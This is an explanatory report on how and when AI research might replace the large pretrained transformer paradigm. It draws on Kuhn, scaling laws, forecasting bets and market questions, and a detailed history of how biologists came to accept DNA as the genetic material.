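# Forecasting when AI research will move beyond its dominant paradigm

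## What a paradigm is, and which one AI research works in

A field's dominant paradigm is the approach that most of its research builds on. In artificial intelligence in 2026, that approach is to train a very large neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A paradigm shift occurs when a field replaces its dominant approach with one that uses different basic methods. Forecasters who try to estimate when this will happen in AI draw on the history of science, AI's own short history, and measurements of how well the current methods still work.

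### Kuhn's account of scientific change

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) defined a paradigm as a scientific achievement that everyone in a field recognizes and that, for a time, provides examples of good problems and solutions. The word soon acquired more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes a narrow sense, a single exemplary piece of work that later researchers imitate, from a broad sense, everything a research community shares, including its theories, instruments, techniques and values. Writers on AI mostly use the broad sense.

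Kuhn called research inside an accepted paradigm normal science. It resembles puzzle-solving because researchers expect each problem to have a solution they can reach with existing methods, and when they fail, their colleagues blame them rather than the paradigm. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm did not lead anyone to expect. Most anomalies do no lasting damage to the paradigm. For sixty years after Newton's computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) was half the observed value, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was sound and the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. A field enters a crisis only when persistent anomalies undermine confidence in everyday research. The crisis ends when normal science solves the problem, researchers set it aside for a later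 generation, or a rival paradigm replaces the old one in a revolution.

Chemistry went through the whole cycle in the eighteenth century. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that bodies supposedly gave off as they burned. In 1756 Joseph Black showed that "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, was distinct from ordinary air, and his successors isolated so many gases that nobody could apply the phlogiston theory to them consistently. Metals also gained weight when roasted, though the theory implied that they should lose it. Chemists patched the theory, some by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight, and by the early 1770s it had almost as many versions as there were chemists working on gases. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected a gas from heated red oxide of mercury. He took it first for nitrous oxide and then for common air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine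 Lavoisier had already recorded doubts about phlogiston in a sealed note in 1772. By 1777 he had concluded that the gas was a separate constituent of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted, and he built a new theory of combustion on that conclusion.

Kuhn concluded from such cases that scientists give up a failing paradigm only when they have another to replace it, since "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". A forecast of a paradigm shift therefore has to cover both the problems with the old approach and the arrival of a new one.

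Kuhn also wrote that, in the main examples, breakdown set in no more than a decade or two before someone announced the new theory. This is weak support for a forecast. Kuhn examined only three cases at length (Copernican astronomy, the chemistry of combustion, and relativity) and treated Copernicus as an exception, which leaves two. Because all of these cases ended in revolution, they cannot show how often a crisis ends without one. The dates are also imprecise. Kuhn thought it safe to say that oxygen was discovered between 1774 and 1777 or shortly after, and regarded any more exact date as arbitrary. Finally, Kuhn limited the book to the physical sciences, partly for coherence and partly for lack of competence in biology.

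AI differs from all of these fields in that its researchers build the thing they study. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Herbert Simon's phrase "science of the artificial" to describe AI, because it aims to create machine intelligence, whereas a natural science describes the world as it is. Dhar still finds Kuhn's scheme useful and applies it to a series of approaches, from hand-written rules to today's pretrained models. The scheme fits AI only loosely, because an anomaly in AI is often just a task at which systems keep failing, and a method can become dominant because it works well, before anyone can explain why.

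### The dominant paradigm of 2026

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number, its weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. Nearly all leading models use one design of network, the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates how much each token in the passage should affect the numbers for every other token. Dhar illustrates the need for attention with a chicken that did not cross the road because it was wet. "It" refers to the road, but if "wet" is changed to "tired", "it" refers to the chicken. A model can get this right only by relating the pronoun to words elsewhere in the sentence.

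Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that the transformer marks a new paradigm in a limited Kuhnian sense. It gave researchers a successful example to copy and left them plenty of further problems to work on, but it did not break with the earlier tradition of neural networks.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. The model reads a passage token by token, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out how the scoring works. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its penalty is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of one quarter costs 2, and certainty costs nothing. The average penalty over a text of T tokens is the loss:

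ℓ = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

Training adjusts the weights to make this number smaller. The number is also the shortest length, in bits per token, to which the text could be compressed using the model's predictions, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Perplexity, a common term in the field, is the same quantity on another scale (2 raised to the power ℓ). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

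Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but does little except continue text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. These later stages used to be a small addition to pretraining. Over the past year they have begun to match and overtake it in the computing power they use, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind.

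Using the model takes additional computation. Reasoning systems write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more. Many can also search the web, run programs or use other tools.

A model in use can consult its notes or the earlier part of a conversation, but its weights do not change until its developer trains it again. Its behaviour can still vary with the text it is given, because attention constructs some of its operations afresh from that text. Giunti and Garavaglia illustrate this with a Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged the model human in 72.8% of 254 conversations when a 187-word prompt described a personality and a style of writing, and in 35.5% of 141 conversations when a 21-word prompt just told it to convince them it was human.

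Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this recipe is not yet enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with human-level ability in all areas. Large research communities are trying to supply what is missing, such as much longer working memory and the ability to keep learning after release. Genewein and colleagues call such work "evolutions" of the paradigm. These are extensions in the sense used here, because they keep the core and add to it, as chain-of-thought reasoning did. A paradigm shift would involve something like a completely new architecture or a different way of optimizing it, and Genewein and colleagues expect one when extensions of the old approach reach their limit.

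### Scaling laws and the pull of the current approach

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of smaller models, plot the loss of each against the computation it took, and extend the curve to models nobody has trained yet. A simple version is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computation, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and A and α are numbers fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction. Progress is thus steady but increasingly expensive.

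*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), an update from the small AI company Magic, gives a recent example. Magic trained four models, each with roughly ten times the computation of the one before, and tested them on private computer code. The loss fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194, so the last tenfold increase in computation brought less than half the improvement of the one before. Yet the third model equalled DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model with freely downloadable weights, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Better training methods within the paradigm can lower the loss at every level of computation, and finding them is the field's normal science. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and little to rare breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

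This predictability favours keeping the current method. A company with a fitted scaling curve can predict roughly how much its next tenfold increase in spending will lower a model's loss. A rival method has no such curve until someone pays for the training runs needed to fit one, and its first small models must compete with a method that thousands of people have spent years tuning. Kuhn's cost of retooling is here a financial cost that a company has to budget for. However, scaling curves could speed up a change once a good rival exists, because small, cheap runs would show that its loss falls more steeply. Simple scaling laws also sometimes break down, as Genewein and colleagues note, and how a lower loss translates into particular abilities remains unclear.

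The curve currently gives researchers little reason to leave the paradigm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that recent gains had come increasingly from later training and from computation at the time of use. In November, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka took the data as support for the view stated in the title of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The data cover only one company's models on one kind of text, and the faster decline has lasted less than a year,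 but they are still strong evidence against any forecast that assumes pretraining has already reached its limit.

### What depends on the date

Many projections of AI progress assume that the present paradigm continues. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for hardware spending, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which compounds to a factor of ten billion over ten years. They consider four routes to more advanced AI, and continued scaling is the only one that can be forecast by fitting past data. A paradigm shift would change the relation between computation and ability, so fits to past data could not be used to predict the new one. The shift could speed up progress, for instance by requiring far less data, or it could make the next few years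 harder to predict in either direction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into infrastructure for training and running AI systems. Most of that infrastructure would keep its value if the next paradigm were a new training method that ran on the same chips, but not if it required analog computing or hardware modelled on the brain, both of which Genewein and colleagues mention as possibilities.

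Safety research is similarly exposed, because many of its methods are designed around the structure of current models. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) wants to train an AI system to answer questions about another model's behaviour, including whether the model's chain of thought drives its answer or merely rationalizes it. The chain-of-thought question does not apply to a system that does not write out its reasoning.

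Policy proposals can depend on the paradigm too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness what a model learns by prediction, and proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share when they set safety standards. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge a limit on perplexity worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They add that developers could game it and that, as Pachocki had already conceded, the measure does not account for advances outside pretraining. Such a limit would not constrain a new paradigm that did without pretraining altogether. Regulators and researchers who expect the current approach to last for decades can specialize in it, but those who expect a shift within five years have reason to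 prefer safeguards that do not depend on how a system works inside.

It is doubtful that anyone can give a useful date. Genewein and colleagues call the prediction of true paradigm shifts "near impossible". This report tests that claim by asking three questions. Can the history of another science, such as molecular biology, show how long a successful paradigm tends to last and what ends it? Which developments in AI would be early signs of a change, and which would be noise? Why do well-informed people who have seen the same evidence give different dates?

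## Stating the question so that a forecast can be scored

Two people could agree on the facts about every AI system built in the next ten years and still disagree about whether a paradigm shift had happened. One might mean a replacement for the transformer, and the other a replacement for neural networks altogether. A forecast therefore needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. These need to specify how large the change must be, how widely it must be adopted, and how to resolve the forecast if the companies involved keep their designs secret.

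### How large a change counts

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judges the size of a shift by the most recent advance that a future system would share with present models. The older that advance is, the larger the shift. He lists the advances behind today's chatbots, among them neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

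Four definitions of a paradigm change are in common use. The narrowest requires only a new architecture, so that the leading models are no longer transformers, though developers may train them much as before. Giunti and Garavaglia argue that the transformer founded a paradigm, which shows that a change of architecture alone can be enough. However, they think the transformer is new because it constructs some of its operations from the input, and they allow that other architectures could do the same. A successor that did so with different parts would be a weaker candidate for a new paradigm than its design might suggest.

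The second definition is a new training objective, under which models learn mainly by something other than predicting the next token. In tweets collected by the blog New Savanna (2021), Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wrote that "new paradigms" meant new learning paradigms. He had no doubt that these would still involve gradient-based optimization of complex architectures, which is deep learning. The third definition is a system in which parts other than the language model, such as a store of facts or a planner, are essential. The fourth is the end of deep learning.

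The definitions are only loosely nested. The end of deep learning would also satisfy the first two, because it would remove the transformer and its training, but not the third, which keeps the language model as a component. One of the first three can also be met without the other two, since a developer can train a transformer on a new objective or put an ordinary language model inside a larger system.

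Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from true shifts partly by whether a very large and active research community is already pursuing a topic with models as large as the most advanced ones. If so, the topic counts as an evolution. They discuss continual learning under this heading, along with Mamba and S4, two designs that do without attention. Pretraining by reinforcement learning is one of their examples of a possible shift. The test is awkward because any rival that attracted thousands of researchers and training runs at the largest scale would become an evolution, so a true shift could come only from work that few people were doing.

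An older definition gives a short description of the current paradigm and counts anything that does not fit it as a shift. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of pure language models, credits it in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) to Miceli-Barone, a postdoctoral researcher at Edinburgh. Miceli-Barone had asked the field for concrete predictions that could turn out false, and offered the definition when Marcus asked what the terms meant. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess what the successor will look like. But the result depends on how broadly one describes the present, and a narrow description turns every extension into a shift. Marcus took the definition to mean that a shift would include a larger architecture that used a language model as one component and had a memory where the system could write and read symbolic statements.

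Marcus also showed how easily loose wording can make a bet hard to settle. Alexander had offered a bet about a "deep learning based model", and Marcus objected that the phrase would fit a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. Another of Alexander's bets concerned a "descendant" of present models. If the first human-level system were half language model and half CYC, a database of hand-written common-sense knowledge, supporters of language models would call it a descendant and Marcus would claim a moral victory for symbolic methods, both with some justification.

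The table applies the four definitions to four developments that people have proposed as the next paradigm. State-space hybrids replace many attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. Text diffusion models produce a whole passage and refine it over several rounds.

| Development | New architecture? | New training objective? | Language model one part among several? | End of deep learning? |
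|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | No | In part: reinforcement learning adds a reward, but to a pretrained model | No | No |
| State-space hybrids | Disputed: depends on how much attention remains | No | No | No |
| Text diffusion models | Usually not: most consist of transformer blocks | Yes | No | No |
| Continual learning | Not in itself | Not in itself: it changes when a model learns | Only if new knowledge goes into a separate memory | No |

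None of the four would end deep learning, and most of the other answers depend on a threshold. Reasoning models, for example, all still begin with pretraining, but if a new objective meant "whatever takes most of the training computation", the growth of later training might already force a forecaster to declare a shift. The third definition also needs a threshold, because present systems already rely on outside tools, so whoever writes the question has to specify how much of the work the other components must do. One reader of Marcus's essay asked whether Memorizing Transformers, a 2022 design that gave the transformer an external memory, was already a paradigm shift.

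State-space hybrids have been the hardest models to classify on Manifold, a website where users trade on forecasts with play money. Under the rules of one market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a transformer if attention layers pass most of the information between tokens. These include layers that use linear attention, a form that takes less computation. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers, so by a count of layers it would not be a transformer. But many state-space layers can be rewritten mathematically as a kind of linear attention, and counting them that way would make Jamba a transformer.

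A question can also compare the change with an earlier one. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art) sets the bar at a design as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks, the earlier models that read text one token at a time. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expects an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (LSTMs were the most successful recurrent networks). Altman's standard is the size of the improvement rather than the difference in design, so a new model could meet either standard without the other. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* combines the two by requiring a model that differs meaningfully from a transformer, is much better in some important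 respect, and is roughly equal at most other tasks. Its creator counts diffusion language models as different enough, but not mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of the network's parts.

### Invention, first frontier use and dominance

Forecasters can also date the start of a paradigm in three ways. Invention is the first public description of the method, first frontier use is when one of the most capable systems first relies on it, and dominance is when most of them do. The adoption lag is the time from invention to dominance.

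The transformer was invented in June 2017. It was first used at the frontier almost immediately, in machine translation, where it clearly beat earlier designs. It took much longer to become dominant across the field. Alexander counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, the first commercial success built on it, and attributes most of the delay to scaling up. Alexander expects a shorter lag next time, because a laboratory that believed in a new method could give it enormous computing power immediately. That lag doesn't include the time a laboratory would take to decide to switch.

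Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), warns against jumping from one of these time scales to another. Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, before any deployment begins. If so, the next paradigm may already have been published, but nobody can confirm when it was invented until it succeeds, because until then it looks like many other papers that led nowhere. It might therefore take a decade before anyone can score a forecast of when the next paradigm will be invented.

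First frontier use is easier to observe but can mislead, since one company may try a method and drop it. The best date to forecast is when a method becomes dominant, provided that forecasters specify how to measure dominance. One way is to use the research literature. Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* traces AI's turn to data-driven machine learning through the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. But paper counts may not match practice, because researchers outside the large companies may keep publishing on a method after developers of the leading systems have abandoned it, or stop while those developers still use it. A new method can also become dominant without the old one disappearing. Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, were still in wide use in 2023, six years after the transformer appeared.

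### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known bet on the subject is between two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that "a Transformer-like model" will still lead on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Rush explained the bet in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that their core had not changed in any important way. Code from 2017 looked much like code from 2022, and the progress had come from data, pretraining and other additions. Rush wondered whether the next five years would be the same. S4 was then doing well on several tasks, and Rush wanted to back the possibility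 that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

Even so, Rush expected to lose. Companies have to gather the computing power and build the systems for a very large model years ahead, which makes them conservative about design. Chipmakers would also build the transformer into their hardware, making alternatives still harder to explore. Rush called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. These arguments are about adoption, so they would hold even if a better architecture already existed.

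In Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, an interview from May 2023, Frankle pointed out that recurrent networks had lasted for decades and looked forward to winning the bet with Rush. Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla replied that much depended on what counted as attention. Frankle then suggested that even a plain, fully connected network was a transformer with very simple attention, a definition so broad that Rush could hardly ever win.

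The two sides have had to settle such points as they arose. According to a Manifold user who asked him, Rush counts mixtures of experts as transformers as long as each expert is one. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would need to talk to Frankle to decide. Other users asked about hybrids such as Jamba, and one complained that the bet's website gave no details.

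The wager has less than a month to run, and Frankle is very likely to win it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, and most hybrids use enough attention to count as "Transformer-like". Forecasters have nevertheless given quite different probabilities. A 2024 question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, asks almost the same thing about the same date. Its forecast rose from 90% in February 2025 to 98% in November, with 19 people taking part. The price on Manifold was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

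A common way to score such numbers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the transformer wins, a forecast of 98% scores (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 and one of 64% scores (0.64 − 1)² = 0.13. If it loses, they score 0.96 and 0.41. A forecaster who was certain about the technology but unsure how the judges would treat hybrids would have had good reason to stay well below 98%, and would score worse for doing so if the transformer wins. Such doubts probably explain some of the gap between the two forecasts, and the weak incentives of play money probably explain some of the rest. Under either explanation, the lower price does not show that traders expected a new architecture.

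### Brooks's "next big thing"

On 1 January 2018, Brooks made a broader forecast, one of a long list of dated predictions that he promised to review every year until 2050. He predicted that the "generally agreed upon" next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that it would be something people were already working on and had published papers about, and that earlier contenders would fail.

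Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts this prediction as correct. The next big thing was the large language model, which reached the public in December 2022 and became generally accepted in 2023. The transformer paper had appeared half a year before the prediction. Brooks admits to getting lucky with the date and having no idea that the next big thing would be language models. A year before settling on them, Brooks thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

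The timing was good, and so was the guess that the key work already existed. But the prediction was for something "beyond deep learning", and large language models are deep learning. Taken literally, it has not come true and has until the end of 2027 to do so. Brooks scored it by whether everyone agreed that something big had arrived, which is closer to the first definition than to the fourth.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) addresses this problem with a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted event but differ in substance. In 2018 a flying car meant a vehicle that could both drive and fly. Companies now use the term for electric aircraft that have no wheels and cannot move on the ground, and Brooks does not accept them. A judge as strict about "beyond deep learning" would have left the AI prediction open. In the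 mid-2026 update, Brooks instead treats every prediction dated before 2030 as settled.

Giving an earliest and a latest year was still useful, because the forecast could then be wrong if the event came too early or too late. But without a probability, readers can't tell how confident the forecaster was. Brooks has since predicted that by 2036, academic work on "neuralish" systems well beyond today's simple artificial neurons will have produced several candidates but no clear winner. This prediction is closer to the fourth definition.

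### When the designs are secret

All of these questions can be resolved only if someone can find out how the leading systems work. In 2022 Potts told Rush that very few people outside Google knew what its PaLM model was like. A year later Frankle, then chief scientist of a company that trained language models, could only guess how GPT-4 handled images. When specialists have to guess, whoever resolves the question will have to guess too.

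Doubtful cases are commonly resolved in favour of the status quo. Manifold's question about language modelling in 2026, for example, was to resolve in favour of the transformer if the contest was too close to call. That is reasonable for a close race, but it would bias the result if the doubt came from secrecy. A company that had found something better than the transformer would have a strong commercial reason to hide it, so evidence would be most likely to be missing when a shift had begun. Forecasters would then be predicting whether companies would disclose a shift more than whether one would occur.

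### A model question

A question that deals with these difficulties could read, "By 31 December of year Y, will a paradigm other than the large pretrained transformer have become dominant among leading AI systems?" Forecasters would give a probability for each of several years, such as 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046. The question would resolve by these criteria:

1. Every 31 December, the resolver takes the five highest-ranked developers on an independent index of AI capability and examines the best general-purpose system that each has released. The question's author names the index, and a substitute in case it closes, at the start.
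2. A system counts as new if its core model, the component that does most of the computation behind an answer, meets one of two conditions. Either it has no attention layers of any kind, or its developer did not pretrain it on a stored body of text or other data. State-space layers do not count as attention.
3. Reasoning models, mixtures of experts, tool use, hybrids with any share of attention, and diffusion models made of transformer blocks are all extensions. So is continual learning that starts from a pretrained transformer.
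4. The new paradigm is dominant once at least three of the five systems count as new at two yearly checks in a row, whether or not they share a method. The date of the second check decides the answer.
5. The resolver accepts a developer's technical report or legal filing, a statement by an outside evaluator who has seen the design, or two independent news reports from people with direct knowledge. A system's speed, price and behaviour can support such evidence but cannot replace it.
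6. If a developer keeps a design secret, the resolver leaves that system unclassified. Where the unclassified systems could change the answer, the resolver waits up to three years for more evidence. After that, three judges named at the start each estimate the probability that the conditions were met. The middle estimate becomes the result, and each forecaster receives the average of the scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by it.
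7. After a "yes", the resolver also records when someone first described each new method in public and when one of the five systems first used it.

The second criterion is biased towards classifying a change as an extension. A design that kept one attention layer among a hundred would not count as a new paradigm, even if everything else were new. But an outsider who has seen the design can apply the rule without judging whether it is different enough. Someone who regards text diffusion as a new paradigm can change the third criterion, forecast again, and compare the two sets of probabilities.

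## What molecular biology shows about the timing of a paradigm change

In the 1930s, biologists generally believed that genes were made of protein, but by the late 1950s most believed they were made of DNA. The papers, letters and laboratory reports of those years survive, so historians can check what people knew at each date and what they could reasonably have predicted from it. This history is therefore a good test of how far ahead anyone can predict such a change, though the lesson may not carry over to AI.

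### Why biologists expected protein

Genes had to have what biologists called specificity, the ability to produce a huge range of very exact effects. Proteins clearly had it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so a chain of 100 units can have any of 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130. DNA has only four kinds of unit, each with one of the bases adenine, guanine, cytosine and thymine. Phoebus Levene, a leading chemist at the Rockefeller Institute, proposed that the four repeated in a fixed order. If this tetranucleotide hypothesis was right, all DNA was essentially the same and could do little more than hold the chromosomes together, a role that Judson, in *The Eighth Day of Creation*, compares to that of the cardboard in a laundered shirt. Chemists could not measure the proportions of the bases accurately, so for years nobody could test the hypothesis properly.

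By the mid-1930s, a growing number of experimental results also seemed to support the protein theory. In 1926 James Sumner showed that one enzyme (a biological catalyst) was a protein, and in 1930 John Northrop showed the same for another. In 1936, according to Cobb's *A Speculative History of DNA* (2016), Wendell Stanley identified the active component of tobacco mosaic virus as a protein. Biologists widely assumed that viruses were similar to genes. Stanley won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for this finding, but it was mistaken, because the virus carries its genes in RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA.

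### Griffith's mice and Avery's fibres

The evidence against it came from research on pneumonia. Pneumococci, bacteria that cause the disease, come in several types that differ in the sugar of the capsule around each cell. Cells with a capsule form smooth colonies and can kill a mouse, while cells that have lost it form rough colonies and are harmless. In 1928 Fred Griffith, a pathologist in London, was testing whether dead smooth cells could supply rough ones with material to rebuild their capsules. *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty* (Bearn, 1985) explains that the surprise came from the controls, in which Griffith injected mice with living rough cells derived from one type and heat-killed smooth cells of another. He expected the mice to survive, but many died, and he recovered living smooth bacteria of the dead cells' type from them. The descendants of these bacteria kept the new type.

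Griffith could rule out the simpler explanations. The heated cells contained nothing alive, and the rough strain could not kill mice by itself. Rough cells sometimes regained a capsule unaided, but always the capsule of their own original type. Something must therefore have passed from the dead cells to the living ones, and Griffith guessed that it was a protein. Researchers at the Rockefeller Institute then simplified the experiment. Martin Dawson and Richard Sia produced the transformation in a test tube. In 1932 Lionel Alloway used a finely filtered extract of the smooth cells, which showed that no intact smooth cell was necessary. The active substance was in solution, so chemists could try to purify it.

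Oswald Avery, who ran the laboratory, did this with Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty. In their 1944 paper (reprinted by Rockefeller University, 1994), they reported getting 10 to 25 milligrams of fibrous material from 75 litres of bacterial culture. They washed the killed cells, extracted them with a bile salt, removed protein with chloroform, digested the capsule sugar with an enzyme, and wound the fibres out of alcohol on a stirring rod. Several tests then indicated that the fibres were DNA, though none was conclusive.

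| Test | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Colour reactions | Negative for protein, strongly positive for DNA | Small amounts of protein |
| Ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus | 1.58 to 1.75 in four samples (1.69 in theory for DNA) | A few per cent of protein |
| Enzymes that digest protein or RNA | No loss of activity | Proteins that resist those enzymes |
| Crude preparations that break down DNA | Complete loss of activity | An effect of other enzymes in the preparations |
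| Antibodies against pneumococci | Only faint reactions | Protein below about 1 part in 50,000 of the solution |
| Centrifuge and electric field | Activity moved with the DNA | Protein bound tightly to the DNA |

The enzymes gave the most telling evidence. Only preparations that broke down known samples of DNA destroyed the material's ability to transform bacteria. Dog serum could no longer do either after being heated to 60°C, while rabbit serum kept some of both abilities until 65°C, as one would expect if a single enzyme in each serum was responsible for both. The purified material was also so potent that three billionths of a gram transformed the bacteria in two of four test tubes.

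Still, some protein could have escaped detection. *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (Stegenga, 2011) puts the amount at up to 5%, and the figures in the 1944 paper support this. Protein is about 16% nitrogen and contains almost no phosphorus, so 5% protein would raise the nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio from 1.69 to about 1.79. The highest and lowest of the four samples differed by more than that. The antibody test could detect 0.02 milligrams of protein per cubic centimetre, but each cubic centimetre of the purified solutions contained only 0.5 to 1 milligram of material, so 2 to 4% protein might have gone unnoticed.

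Avery, MacLeod and McCarty acknowledged in their paper that minute amounts of some other substance might have caused the transformation. They also declined to choose between four biological explanations of it, although Avery had written to his brother in 1943 that the transforming substance "may be a gene".

### Mirsky's objection

The most persistent critic was Alfred Mirsky, an expert on DNA at the same institute, who had supplied some of the known DNA for Avery's enzyme tests. Mirsky argued that a trace of protein was causing the transformation. Some proteins resist the enzymes Avery had used, and DNA wrapped around a protein might have shielded it from them. Mirsky was studying a complex of DNA and protein from cell nuclei, and thought the transforming substance was a similar complex.

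Recent history supported Mirsky. In the 1920s Richard Willstätter, perhaps the foremost organic chemist of the time, had reported enzyme activity in preparations that seemed free of protein. Northrop then showed that the preparations had contained traces of protein. Judson quotes René Dubos, a colleague of Avery's, as saying that the affair was "on everybody's mind". A forecaster looking for similar cases in 1944 would have found this one first and concluded that Avery was probably wrong.

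Avery's laboratory answered with better measurements. In 1946 McCarty and Avery reported that they had purified the enzyme that breaks down DNA. The enzyme still digested protein slightly, but Bearn reports that detecting this took 100,000 times as much enzyme as destroying the transforming activity did. Rollin Hotchkiss, who had joined the work, measured the remaining amino acids directly. By about 1947, according to *Report of Dr. Avery*, the purified transforming material was no more than 0.6% protein by weight. Its amino acid content had fallen steadily as Hotchkiss purified it, and it was still highly active. Steps that removed protein in general seemed unlikely to concentrate one active protein. Hotchkiss later found that nearly all of the apparent amino acid was glycine, which forms when adenine, one of DNA's bases, breaks down. That reduced the upper limit on protein to 0.02%, a figure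 he did not publish until 1952.

Even a protein content of 0.02% would not have satisfied a determined critic. The three billionths of a gram that could transform a culture would still have contained up to 0.6 trillionths of a gram of protein, or about seven million molecules of a protein of ordinary size (molecular weight 50,000). No purification method could remove every molecule. In 1950 Mirsky still held that undetectable traces of protein might be necessary for the transforming activity, and Bearn comments that there is no criterion for when a reasonable doubt becomes unreasonable.

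### Why a weaker experiment persuaded more people

The best-known evidence for DNA came from the bacteriophage, or phage, T2, a virus that attacks bacteria and is little more than DNA in a coat of protein. In *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, Hershey and Chase (1952) labelled some phages with radioactive sulfur, which protein contains, and others with radioactive phosphorus, since DNA contains phosphorus but no sulfur. They let the phages infect bacteria, then shook the empty coats off the cells in a kitchen blender. This released 75% of the sulfur and only 15% of the phosphorus, and the infected cells could still produce new phages. The new phages contained less than 1% of the parents' sulfur but at least 30% of their phosphorus.

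The experiment showed that most of the phage's protein did not have to enter the cell. Hershey and Chase admitted that a small amount of protein, or a protein without sulfur, could still have entered. They concluded only that DNA had "some function" in the phage's growth and warned against further chemical inferences.

The possible contamination was much larger than Hotchkiss's limit. A T2 phage is about half protein and half DNA by weight, so if a quarter of the protein and 85% of the DNA stayed with the cells, the phage material there was about 23% protein. Much of this protein was probably coat stuck to the outside of the cells. The figures for the offspring are stricter but still allow about 3% protein, which is similar to the uncertainty in 1944 and over 100 times Hotchkiss's figure. They also do not rule out a protein that entered the cell, acted there and was not passed on to the offspring.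 Stegenga considers the two methods equally open to Mirsky's objection, and Bearn thinks the phage data were much less decisive. Cobb recounts that Hershey himself argued at a 1953 conference that DNA was probably not the only carrier of heredity.

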